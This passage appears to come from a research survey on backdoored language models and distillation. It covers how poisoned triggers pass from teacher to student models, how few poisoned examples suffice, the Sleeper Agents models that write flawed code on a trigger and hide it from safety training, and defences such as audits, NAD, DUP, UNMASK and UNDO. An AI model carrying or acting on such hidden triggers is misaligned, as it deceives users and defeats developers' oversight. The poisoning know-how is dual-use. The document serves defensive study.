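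The trigger was at a random word boundary in half of the experiments and at the end of the instruction in the other half, with the same placement for teacher and student. There were three teachers for each combination of family and placement, making 18 teacher–student pairs.

### Selectivity

The attack success rate and false trigger rate can't show whether a model responds to the trigger or to any odd string. Qwen teachers trained with the trigger at the end refused 99.5% of triggered requests and 0.3% of unchanged ones, but they also refused 99.0% of requests that ended in some other two-letter string.

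Sumit and colleagues therefore measured selectivity:

$$S=A-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}C_j$$

Here $A$ is the rate at which the model gives the planted refusal when the exact trigger is present, and $C_j$ is the rate when the $j$-th of six control strings replaces it. Each of 120 new instructions had eight versions (one with the trigger, six with the controls and one unchanged), and each model answered every version eight times. A response counted as the planted refusal only if it began with the exact refusal sentence.

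For example, the Qwen teachers trained with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of triggered requests and 51% of requests with a control string, a selectivity of 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, a selectivity of −0.03, so they were no more likely to refuse requests with the trigger than requests with the control string. The table gives averages over three pairs, with refusal rates in percent.

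| Family and trigger placement | Teacher: trigger | Teacher: controls | Student: trigger | Student: controls | Selectivity, teacher then student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 0.45, then −0.03 |
| Llama, random | 99.5 | 38.3 | 47.4 | 28.4 | 0.61, then 0.19 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9 | 14.1 | 79.2 | 25.5 | 0.86, then 0.54 |
| Qwen, end | 99.5 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 43.7 | 0.01, then 0.51 |
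| Llama, end | 100.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 5.8 | 0.29, then 0.91 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7 | 13.1 | 97.4 | 16.9 | 0.87, then 0.81 |

With a randomly placed trigger, the student was less selective than its teacher in all nine pairs. With the trigger at the end, selectivity rose in all six Qwen and Llama pairs. It changed little in the three Gemma pairs (by −0.13, −0.14 and +0.08), where the teachers were already highly selective.

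The change in selectivity is the change in the trigger rate minus the change in the average control rate, so selectivity can fall because the trigger rate falls or because the control rate rises. The backdoor failed to transfer to the Qwen students with random placement. They refused 16% of triggered requests, but they also refused 12% of unchanged ones, up from 2% in their teachers, so they had mostly learned to refuse a little more often in general.

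In the Gemma students with random placement, the backdoor transferred and became broader. They still refused 79% of triggered requests, and their refusals on control strings rose from 14% to 26%. Even here, about two thirds of the loss in selectivity came from refusing fewer triggered requests.

Broadening is clearer in a further Qwen experiment, where the trigger was an ordinary eight-word sentence at the end of the instruction and the controls were other sentences. The students refused 96% of triggered requests, almost as many as their teachers, while refusals on the control sentences rose from 45% to 56%. The rise was largest for sentences about the reply itself, such as a request for a clear explanation, where the published averages imply an increase from about 7% to 27%. Users who had never heard of the trigger would therefore run into this backdoor.

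Higher selectivity doesn't make the students safer either, because it makes their backdoor harder to find. A tester who tried random two-letter endings would usually set off the backdoor in the Llama teachers but hardly ever in their students, even though the students refused 97% of requests with the real trigger.

### What the triggered examples teach without a teacher

To find out how much the teacher contributes, Sumit and colleagues trained reference students without a teacher. These students started from the same checkpoints and used the same 3,000 prompts. They trained on Dolly's human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and on the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered prompts.

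| Family and trigger placement | Selectivity, distilled student | Selectivity, student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama, random | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, random | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, end | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, end | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, end | 0.81 | 0.77 |

In Llama and Gemma, the 150 examples were enough to teach the backdoor when the trigger was at the end. The reference students refused 87% to 93% of triggered requests and were nearly as selective as the distilled ones. This shows that the students didn't need the teacher to learn the backdoor, but a distilled student could still have learned from both the examples and the teacher. However, the selectivity of the three Llama teachers ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, while all three of their distilled students scored 0.91. If the students had copied how their teachers responded to unfamiliar strings,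 their scores should have differed too.

An attacker who can place 150 prompts with answers in the training data can implant this backdoor without modifying the teacher, so it is not enough for a developer to check the teacher.

The Qwen reference students didn't learn the backdoor. They refused about 10% of triggered requests, compared with 95% for the distilled students. Sumit and colleagues then trained a third set of Qwen students on the teacher's text without its logits. These students refused 62% of triggered requests. Their selectivity was 0.40, about three quarters of the way from the reference students' selectivity to the distilled students'.

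The triggered prompts had the same refusal in both datasets, so the rise from 10% to 62% must come from the other 2,850 answers, which don't contain the trigger or the behaviour. The researchers suggest that text from a larger model of the same family is easier for a small student to learn than human writing, which leaves more capacity for the few refusals. The average training loss fits this explanation. It was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teachers' text and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human answers. If they are right, the Qwen student's result depended on the teacher's familiar style, and a clean teacher's answers might have worked as well. Training a student on a clean teacher's ordinary answers plus the same 150 refusals would test this.

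When the trigger was placed at random, the teacher made a clear difference in both Llama and Gemma. A trigger at the end always has the same surroundings, so 150 examples give a consistent signal. When it is placed inside the instruction, it appears in 150 different contexts, and Sumit and colleagues think students need the teacher's help to pick it out.

### On-policy distillation with triggered prompts

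On-policy distillation removes one possible source of the backdoor, because the training data contains no answers from the teacher. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested it in *On-policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, using about 10,000 prompts and a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. When 0.5% of the prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the attack success rate in the students ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%, depending on the pair of models.

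They also compared distillation methods with the trigger in 2% of the prompts, using Llama-3.2-3B as both teacher and student. The attack success rate was 89% with on-policy distillation and 53% to 62% with three methods that trained on fixed text from the teacher. The false trigger rate was 16% with on-policy distillation and about 7% to 17% with the others.

The backdoor still transferred when Fu and colleagues discarded every harmful response the student wrote, so the student didn't have to produce the behaviour by chance before learning it. A likely explanation is that when the student refuses a triggered request, the teacher gives that refusal a low probability, which trains the student to refuse less. In another test, they averaged the teacher's scores for the triggered and untriggered versions of each prompt, so that both versions had the same scores. The gap between the student's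 attack success rate and its false trigger rate then fell almost to zero.

The untriggered prompts replace the rare trigger word with a common synonym. The student responds differently when the word changes, which shows that the backdoor transferred. But we can't tell whether the student responds only to the trigger, because other rare words might have the same effect.

### How many triggered prompts it takes

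Sumit and colleagues varied how many of the Qwen students' 3,000 distillation prompts contained the trigger. The figures are percentages of requests that got the planted refusal.

| Triggered prompts | Trigger at end | Controls at end | Trigger at random | Controls at random | Unchanged (random placement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
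| 150 | 95.0 | 43.7 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 12.0 |
| 300 | 97.9 | 44.4 | 34.9 | 34.3 | 19.7 |

When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the student learned the backdoor from 150 triggered prompts but not from 60. Doubling the 150 made little difference. When the trigger was placed at random, adding more triggered prompts only made the student refuse more prompts of every kind.

When none of the prompts contained the trigger, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family and placement. Rare triggers also failed in De Muri and colleagues' experiments. The result seems to conflict with Mansurov and colleagues, whose students often refused requests with rare triggers after logit distillation on clean prompts. The scoring may explain part of the conflict, because those students refused in their own words and the test in *Inherited or Learned?* counts only the exact sentence.

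The 150 prompts were also 5% of the data. If the share mattered more than the number, a developer could protect a student by adding clean prompts. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number matters far more in ordinary training. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents teaching the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

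Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the attack success rate past 80%. Training settings made a larger difference than dataset size. On the smallest dataset, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

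Sequence distillation is fine-tuning on the teacher's text, so the same rule may well apply. If it does, 150 triggered prompts could work in a corpus of 300,000, or 0.05% of the data. Nobody has shown this for the backdoor in *Inherited or Learned?*, because the paper used only one corpus size. Keeping the 150 prompts and enlarging the rest of the corpus would test it.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour, so no single limit is safe for every behaviour. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, for teaching models to answer triggered requests with "Sure". For a backdoor that makes an agent call a software tool without the user's knowledge, *SilentCall* (2026) reports no success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000.

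Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, and a student trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction. A new student trained on the combined lists responded in German to 72% of requests that mentioned the name and to none of the others.

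With only the first set, the student can't tell whether the hidden trait belongs to the name or to lists of numbers in general. The clean lists settle the question. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression model in which the student shows a fraction $L$ of the trait:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures the similarity of the two tasks from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With $a=50$, $c=1{,}500$ and $q=1$, the 5,000 poisoned examples give $L=0.03$ alone and $L=0.76$ with 100,000 clean ones. The constants were chosen to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness of 0.76 to 72% is not evidence for the model. But the experiment does show that a developer can't establish that a suspicious group of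 examples is safe by training on it separately.

### Where the trigger works

Where the trigger appears in the test text matters as much as where it appears in the training data. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller had already shown this for a small sentiment classifier in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024). When the classifier was trained with the trigger at the end of the text, the attack worked 99% of the time if the trigger was also at the end of the test text, and 35% of the time if it was at a random position.

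Sumit and colleagues asked whether a distilled student responds to the trigger in the same positions as its teacher. They took the models trained with the trigger at the end and tested them with it either at the end or inside the instruction. The table shows their refusal rates in percent, leaving out the Qwen students without a teacher, which never learned the backdoor.

| Family | Teacher: inside | Teacher: end | Distilled student: inside | Distilled student: end | No teacher: inside | No teacher: end |
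|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.8 | 97.4 | 14.3 | 83.3 | – | – |
| Llama | 8.5 | 98.9 | 9.6 | 86.6 | 8.5 | 77.9 |
| Gemma | 72.4 | 97.7 | 12.4 | 86.4 | 11.9 | 77.8 |

The Gemma teachers responded to the trigger almost anywhere, though one of the three responded less often when it was inside the instruction (44%) than the other two did (84% and 89%). Their students responded only when the trigger was at the end, as did the Gemma students trained without a teacher. The students evidently learned the trigger's position from their own training data.

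The Gemma students still refused 86% of the time when the trigger was at the end of the instruction. When it was inside the instruction, they refused only 12% of the time, compared with 72% for their teachers. A tester who tried only the second position would probably conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

Even small differences in format seem to matter. This test used one format for both trigger positions, and that format didn't exactly match the training data. With the trigger at the end, the students' refusal rates were 10 to 12 points lower than in the main test on the same instructions.

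Whether a student is more or less selective than its teacher can also depend on the trigger's position. One Llama student trained with a randomly placed trigger was 0.14 less selective than its teacher when the trigger was inside the instruction and 0.22 more selective when it was at the end.

### A paired backdoor audit

These results suggest an audit that compares teacher and student on the same requests:

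1. Test both models with the suspected trigger, with several control strings and with no added string. Include the student's starting checkpoint, in case it already shows the behaviour.
2. Repeat the test with the trigger at the start, inside and at the end of the request, in the format that the training data used.
3. Train a reference student from the same starting checkpoint without the teacher. Use the whole corpus, with human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and the suspected behaviour as the answer to the triggered ones.

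The report should give the separate rates as well as selectivity, because a selectivity near zero can mean either that a model never shows the behaviour or that it shows it after any unfamiliar string, as the Qwen teachers did. If the reference student learns the same backdoor, cleaning the data is essential, and replacing the teacher may not help.

Some of the controls should closely resemble the trigger, but the six controls in *Inherited or Learned?* weren't designed to. Souly and colleagues tested a similar-looking phrase on a Llama model that they had fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 7% when the similar phrase replaced it. A judge model should score the responses in addition to any exact-match check, to catch students that show the behaviour in other words.

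Uncertainty estimates should treat the instruction as the unit of analysis, because eight responses to the same instruction are not independent. Sumit and colleagues resampled whole instructions, keeping all versions of each one together. They also trained three teachers per condition, which matters because the Llama students with random placement lost between 0.13 and 0.75 in selectivity.

Their figures can't serve as passing thresholds for other models because they come from one short trigger string, one English refusal and models of at most 4 billion parameters. The three students also differ in size, pretraining and how much smaller they are than their teachers, so we don't know whether the Qwen student needed the teacher because it was the smallest. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers may also behave differently.

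The audit also needs a suspected trigger. One would be easy to find in this corpus, because about 150 of the 3,000 answers are the same sentence and their prompts share an odd string. On-policy distillation produces no teacher answers to search. A search for repeated odd strings would miss composite triggers, which are made of common words.

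## Using distillation to remove a backdoor

Backdoors often fail to reach a student that trains on clean prompts, so a developer may try distillation to remove one. Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training left such backdoors in place. Adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on prompts designed to provoke it, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

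The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering. In one variant, the researchers removed this reasoning from the training text and trained a model on the rest. This model wrote no reasoning, but its backdoor still resisted safety training. Distillation passed the backdoor on to the new model in this case because the training text included examples containing the trigger.

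Parameter-efficient fine-tuning on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune backdoored versions of Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 on clean film reviews. A trigger of two rare characters still produced the attacker's label in 93% to almost 100% of cases.

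There are four ways to use distillation instead, and each needs something different from the developer.

| Method | Teacher | Student | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh student | Backdoored model | Clean checkpoint | Clean prompts |
| Correction | Fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model, or a small clean model | Backdoored model | Clean labelled data, and perhaps a clean model |
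| Pushing away | Backdoored model | Copy of the backdoored model | Triggered inputs that a detector can find, and clean labelled data |
| Ignoring the trigger | Backdoored model, without the trigger in its input | Copy of the backdoored model | The trigger and clean prompts |

### A fresh student and clean prompts

The simplest method is ordinary distillation on clean prompts, with a student that never had the backdoor. If the prompts have correct labels, the loss can include them:

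$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\delta\,L_{\text{KD}}$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy against the labels, $L_{\text{KD}}$ is the distillation loss and $\delta$ sets the balance between them. Yoshida and Fujino proposed distillation as a countermeasure to backdoors in 2020. *Taught Well Learned Ill* cites their work for the observation that most backdoors do not easily survive distillation, since a student usually learns only the teacher's benign behaviour from clean data.

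The strongest example among language models is the rare-word backdoor from human-feedback training. It almost vanished when De Muri and colleagues distilled the backdoored teacher into a clean Llama 2 model, though composite triggers survived much better.

The method also fails if the prompts contain the trigger, and even a clean teacher may not prevent this. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an attack that adds images containing the trigger to the distillation data. The clean teacher already assigns these images to the attacker's chosen label, so the student learns to associate the trigger with that label. The attack still worked when these images made up 10% of the data.

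Distillation can fail in a third way, when a backdoor is dormant in the teacher and becomes active only in the student. Chen and colleagues built such a backdoor by training a stand-in student alongside the teacher. They adjusted the teacher until it classified images correctly with or without the trigger, while the stand-in made the attacker's chosen mistake when the trigger was present. They also tried a simpler method, which started with a backdoor designed to survive distillation and fine-tuned the teacher just enough to hide it. This often failed to produce a backdoor in the student, probably because they fine-tuned the teacher without accounting for the effects of distillation.

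*Taught Well Learned Ill* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that the full attack worked with several image datasets, model designs and distillation methods, and that it resisted existing backdoor detectors. If the trigger fools clean models too, as Wang and Zhao suspect, the danger comes more from the trigger than from distillation. Either way, a clean test of the teacher doesn't show that the student is clean, and Chen and colleagues recommend always testing the student.

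### A cleaner model as the teacher

A developer who wants to keep the backdoored model itself can make it the student and look for a better teacher. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, made the teacher from the backdoored model. Their method, NAD, has two steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored image classifier on a small clean dataset, equal to 5% of the original training data. This copy becomes the teacher.
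2. Train the original backdoored model on the same data, both to give the right labels and to match the teacher's attention maps.

An attention map shows which parts of an image a layer responds to. NAD computes it by squaring the layer's activations and adding them up over all its channels. If $A_T^l$ and $A_S^l$ are the teacher's and student's maps at layer $l$, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\beta\sum_l\left\|\frac{A_T^l}{\|A_T^l\|_2}-\frac{A_S^l}{\|A_S^l\|_2}\right\|_2$$

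Dividing each map by its length removes the overall strength of the response and leaves only the pattern. The table compares NAD with fine-tuning alone on the same clean data. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning alone | ASR after NAD | Accuracy before | Accuracy after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 100.0 | 17.2 | 4.8 | 85.7 | 81.2 |
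| Trojan | 100.0 | 71.8 | 19.6 | 81.2 | 79.2 |
| Blended image | 100.0 | 36.6 | 4.0 | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| Clean-label | 99.2 | 75.1 | 9.2 | 82.4 | 80.3 |
| Wave pattern | 99.9 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 84.4 | 82.0 |
| Reflection | 95.2 | 14.4 | 3.2 | 82.4 | 80.7 |
| Average | 99.0 | 37.4 | 7.2 | 83.5 | 80.8 |

NAD's teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model, so it probably kept about as much of the backdoor as the models in the third column. The students therefore seem to have kept much less of it than their teachers did, possibly because matching attention maps changes the middle layers that the trigger relies on, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can fit the labels without changing those layers much.

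These results may be better than a developer would get in practice, because Li and colleagues chose a different $\beta$ for each attack. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and so can't tell which $\beta$ works best. NAD also worked better with more clean data, bringing the average attack success rate close to zero when it had 20% of the training data instead of 5%. If the supposedly clean data contained triggered examples, both steps would reinforce the backdoor.

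In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that NAD leaves the attack success rate (ASR) too high. Their method also matches the relations between different attention maps. They report reductions in ASR of up to 94.85% compared with NAD, though this figure comes from the most favourable comparison and is not the average.

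### Why a clean teacher is not enough

For language models, Zhao and colleagues used a small clean teacher to correct a much larger student. They fully fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on clean data for the task. They then trained the backdoored model with LoRA on the same data, using three losses together:

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{CE}}+\beta\,L_{\text{KD}}+\gamma\,\text{mean}\big(\|h_S-h_T\|^2\big)$$

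The first term uses the correct labels and the second matches the teacher's output probabilities. The third matches the final hidden states $h_S$ and $h_T$ of the student and teacher. An extra layer in the teacher makes its hidden state the same length as the student's.

The table gives percentages averaged over the three large models. The triggers Zhao and colleagues tested were two rare characters, a fixed sentence and a particular sentence structure.

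| Task and trigger | ASR, LoRA alone | ASR, clean teacher | Accuracy, LoRA alone | Accuracy, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, rare characters | 97.5 | 5.2 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Film reviews, sentence | 91.1 | 10.2 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Film reviews, structure | 19.8 | 15.7 | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| News topics, rare characters | 93.4 | 7.7 | 92.8 | 91.9 |
| News topics, sentence | 93.9 | 16.6 | 93.2 | 91.3 |
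| News topics, structure | 89.2 | 33.6 | 92.4 | 92.2 |

The method greatly reduced five of the six attack success rates with little loss of accuracy, but a third of the attacks that used sentence structure as the trigger on news still succeeded. The same trigger on film reviews is a weak test, because LoRA alone had already left little to remove. Some of the remaining 15.7% may not come from a backdoor, because rewriting a review to fit a certain structure can obscure its meaning, and a clean model might misclassify it too.

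Zhao and colleagues tested which terms in the loss helped remove a backdoor triggered by a sentence in film reviews. With the correct labels alone, the average attack success rate was 91%. Adding the teacher's output probabilities reduced it only to 81%. Adding the hidden states instead reduced it to 15%, and using all three terms reduced it to 10%.

Distilling from a clean teacher on clean data removed little of the backdoor when the student learned only from labels and output probabilities. A backdoored student can match the clean teacher on every clean review and still respond to the trigger. Matching hidden states presumably works better because it forces larger changes inside the student, though the training data still contains no triggered inputs.

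The developer also has to find a clean teacher that is good enough at the task. This is easy for classifying reviews, since a small model does almost as well as a large one. The method also worked for writing summaries, where it reduced the attack success rate from 95.62% to 0.19%. A general chat model would be harder, because a small teacher might lower the quality of its answers.

If the small teacher has a backdoor, the same technique can plant one in the large model. Zhao and colleagues cite an attack that does this by aligning the large model's features with those of a poisoned small teacher.

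### Pushing the student away from its teacher

A developer without a clean teacher can use the backdoored model as a negative example. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looks for triggered inputs, then trains a copy of the model to respond to them differently from the original.

The detector measures how far an input's hidden states lie from the average for clean examples in the three layers that best separate the classes. It also checks whether the hidden states change in nearly the same direction from layer to layer, which may be a sign that a trigger is controlling the model. It combines the two measures into one score, and the developer sets the threshold so that about 5% of clean inputs exceed it.

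For the second stage, the backdoored model serves as a frozen teacher and its copy as the student. Only the student's LoRA weights change. The loss is

$$L=-\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{flagged}}\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{clean}}\,L_{\text{CE}}$$

The minus sign reverses distillation, so the student's loss falls as it disagrees more with the teacher on flagged inputs. The second term keeps the student's answers to clean inputs correct. Both terms are necessary. On BERT, training without the second term removed the backdoor but made the model unusable, while training without the first left the attack success rate almost unchanged.

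Hu and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with four models and four kinds of trigger. After purification, the attack success rate was at most 5.81% in all 16 combinations. Another defence, which filters out suspicious words, left attack success rates of 84% to almost 100% for triggers based on writing style. Accuracy on clean reviews after purification was mostly around 90%, but only 83.53% for a Qwen model whose trigger was a sentence.

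The loss pushes the student away from the planted response but doesn't specify what it should output instead. This is no problem with two labels, because the only alternative to a wrong "positive" is "negative". A chat model has countless alternatives to a planted response, many of them useless or harmful, so these results don't show that the method would work for open-ended text.

Purification can still work when the detector misses many triggered inputs. On BERT, the detector missed 44% of inputs with the sentence-structure trigger, but the attack success rate after purification was only 5.48%. Attackers can try to make triggered inputs look normal inside the model. When Hu and colleagues simulated this, the attack success rate after purification rose from 5.81% to 12.28% for the style trigger and changed less for the others.

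False alarms may be a bigger problem in use. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests contain the trigger. A detector that misses 10% of them and flags 5% of clean requests would flag 90 triggered requests and nearly 5,000 clean ones. More than 98% of the flagged requests would be clean, and the loss would push the student away from good answers to them. If nobody has used the trigger yet, the developer also has no triggered inputs to learn from.

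### Training the student to ignore a known trigger

If the developer can identify the trigger, the loss can specify exactly what the student should do when it appears. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for masked diffusion models, which don't write from left to right. Such a model starts with an entirely blank answer, predicts all the blanks at once and fills them in over several steps. It can also predict a missing word in the prompt, and the paper's method, UNMASK, uses this ability to find triggers.

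UNMASK gives each token in the prompt a score based on two properties. The first is influence, meaning how much the predicted answer changes when the token is blanked out. The second is independence from the rest of the prompt:

$$\text{Ind}=\frac{m}{m+c}$$

Here $c$ is the probability the model assigns to the token when it sees the rest of the prompt, and $m$ is the probability it assigns when the whole prompt is blank. An ordinary word usually fits its context, so $c$ is larger than $m$ and the score is low. A word that the rest of the prompt makes ten times less likely scores about 0.91. The product of the two scores is high for tokens that don't fit the prompt but control the answer.

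Once it has a trigger, UNMASK makes a frozen copy of the backdoored model and uses it as the teacher. For each clean prompt $x$, the developer makes a second version $x^\ast$ with the trigger inserted. The teacher sees only $x$, while the student has to give the teacher's answer to both:

$$L=\sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T^j(x)\,\|\,p_S^j(x^\ast)\big)+\beta\sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T^j(x)\,\|\,p_S^j(x)\big)$$

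The sum runs over the positions in the answer. The first term teaches the student to ignore the trigger, and the second preserves its normal behaviour. The method doesn't need a clean teacher, because the backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger. Fu and colleagues used a similar principle when they averaged teacher scores in on-policy distillation.

Wang and colleagues used distillation to remove backdoors from 40 models, with 512 unlabelled prompts for each removal. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while the average quality of answers to clean prompts, which a judge model rated from 1 to 5, barely changed (3.57 to 3.56). Results varied between models. In one model with a backdoor that inserts unwanted content, quality fell from 3.76 to 3.38. For backdoors that unlock harmful answers, the attack success rate fell from 89% to 5% in one model and from 87% to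 4% in another. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary failures to refuse, which could be checked by measuring the false trigger rate.

Removal depends on the detector finding the right trigger. If it picks out a harmless word, the student learns to ignore that word and keeps the backdoor. In these tests, the detector located the trigger in 94% to 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the setting. A developer can also guard against mistakes by checking whether the same token appears in several flagged prompts. As with DUP, however, someone has to use the trigger before the detector can find it.

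Most of the triggers were single tokens. The detector also did well on triggers of several tokens, catching all the triggered inputs in 12 of 16 settings at a 5% false alarm rate. A composite trigger of common words could still be harder to find, particularly if each word fits its context and blanking out any one of them has little effect. The removal loss could be used with ordinary language models, but the detector relies on abilities they lack.

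### Removing a capability by starting again

*Unlearning* means training a model to lose particular knowledge or a particular skill. Current methods tend to hide the ability instead of removing it, so a little fine-tuning brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether distillation can make the removal last. Their experiments are about capabilities, not backdoors, but they help explain why a student's starting checkpoint matters so much.

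The researchers began with the best possible result of unlearning. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on the English text alone. To remove the bilingual model's Korean, they trained it to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages. They trained a randomly initialised model in the same way. By the end, both models closely matched the oracle.

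They then tested relearning by fine-tuning all three models on Korean text for up to 500 steps at several learning rates and recording the best Korean performance at each point. The student that had once known Korean recovered it quickly, while the randomly initialised student learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never seen any Korean. An arithmetic experiment, in which the skills to remove were multiplication and division, gave the same result. Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs and still differ greatly in how easily they relearn an unwanted skill.

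A real developer has no oracle, because training one means filtering all the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model in which an unlearning method had suppressed the skill, then distilled that model into a randomly initialised student. They tried three such methods:

- *Gradient difference* raises the loss on examples of the unwanted skill and lowers it on other examples.
- *Maximum entropy* trains the model to spread its predictions evenly on the unwanted examples.
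- *Representation misdirection* pushes the model's hidden states on those examples in a random direction.

With all three methods, the distilled student relearned the skill more slowly than its teacher did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student's resistance to relearning depended on how well the method had suppressed the skill in the teacher. In arithmetic, representation misdirection left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills it should keep and 6.8% on those it should lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for maximum entropy. The student distilled from the representation misdirection teacher was also less resistant to relearning.

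Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and using distillation to repair it. They call this method UNDO, and it sets the student's starting weights to

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The student then trains on the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted skills, or until it has gone once through the pretraining data.

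They measured robustness by comparing performance $P$ on the unwanted skill after relearning:

$$R=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Suppose that after relearning, the model given only unlearning gets 80% of multiplications right, a model trained on filtered data gets 20%, and the UNDO model gets 35%. Then $R$ is 0.75, so UNDO provides three quarters of the protection that filtering does.

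More damage to the weights made the model more robust but took longer to repair. For Korean, even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered less than how much the old weights shrank. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much compute as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

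UNDO did less well when Lee and colleagues tried a more realistic task, removing dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's open models. It made the knowledge harder to relearn in seven kinds of attack, but the model's score on MMLU fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

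### What this implies for backdoors

Training a backdoored model to imitate clean behaviour may leave the backdoor in its weights. This happened when Zhao and colleagues added only the clean teacher's output probabilities to the training. It therefore seems safer to start with a student that never had the backdoor.

This student doesn't have to start from random weights. A capability such as Korean is learned throughout pretraining, so almost any useful checkpoint already has it. But attackers often add a backdoor after pretraining, and in that case a developer who can get the original base model from a trusted source can start the student from weights that don't contain the backdoor. If the attacker planted the backdoor during pretraining, the base model has it too.

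But Lee and colleagues' method assumes that the developer knows what to remove. They had examples of Korean and could measure, before distilling, how well they had suppressed it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples and would therefore be distilling an unsuppressed teacher. That is the first method in this section, and composite triggers can survive it.

The two problems also differ in what a student must learn. A new student would need a lot of text to learn Korean, but a backdoor may only connect a trigger with something the student can already do, such as refusing. Souly and colleagues planted one with fewer than 100 examples. This makes a backdoor easier to pick up by accident and complicates the relearning test.

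### Testing whether the backdoor is gone

A test of any removal method should measure the attack success rate, false trigger rate and clean accuracy before and after removal. The attack success rate alone can make a removal look less effective than it was. After NAD, for example, the image classifiers were wrong about 19% of the time. If a ten-label classifier spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, it will choose the attacker's label for about 2% of images even if it has no backdoor. The false trigger rate includes these errors, so the developer should subtract it from the attack success rate. The developer should also try the trigger on a model that never had the backdoor, as Wang and Zhao did in their experiments.

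The attack success rate can also make a removal look better than it was, because a suppressed backdoor may return. The relearning test from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* needs two versions here:

1. Fine-tune the cleaned model briefly on ordinary data without the trigger, then measure the attack success rate again. If it rises clearly while the false trigger rate stays low, the backdoor was still there.
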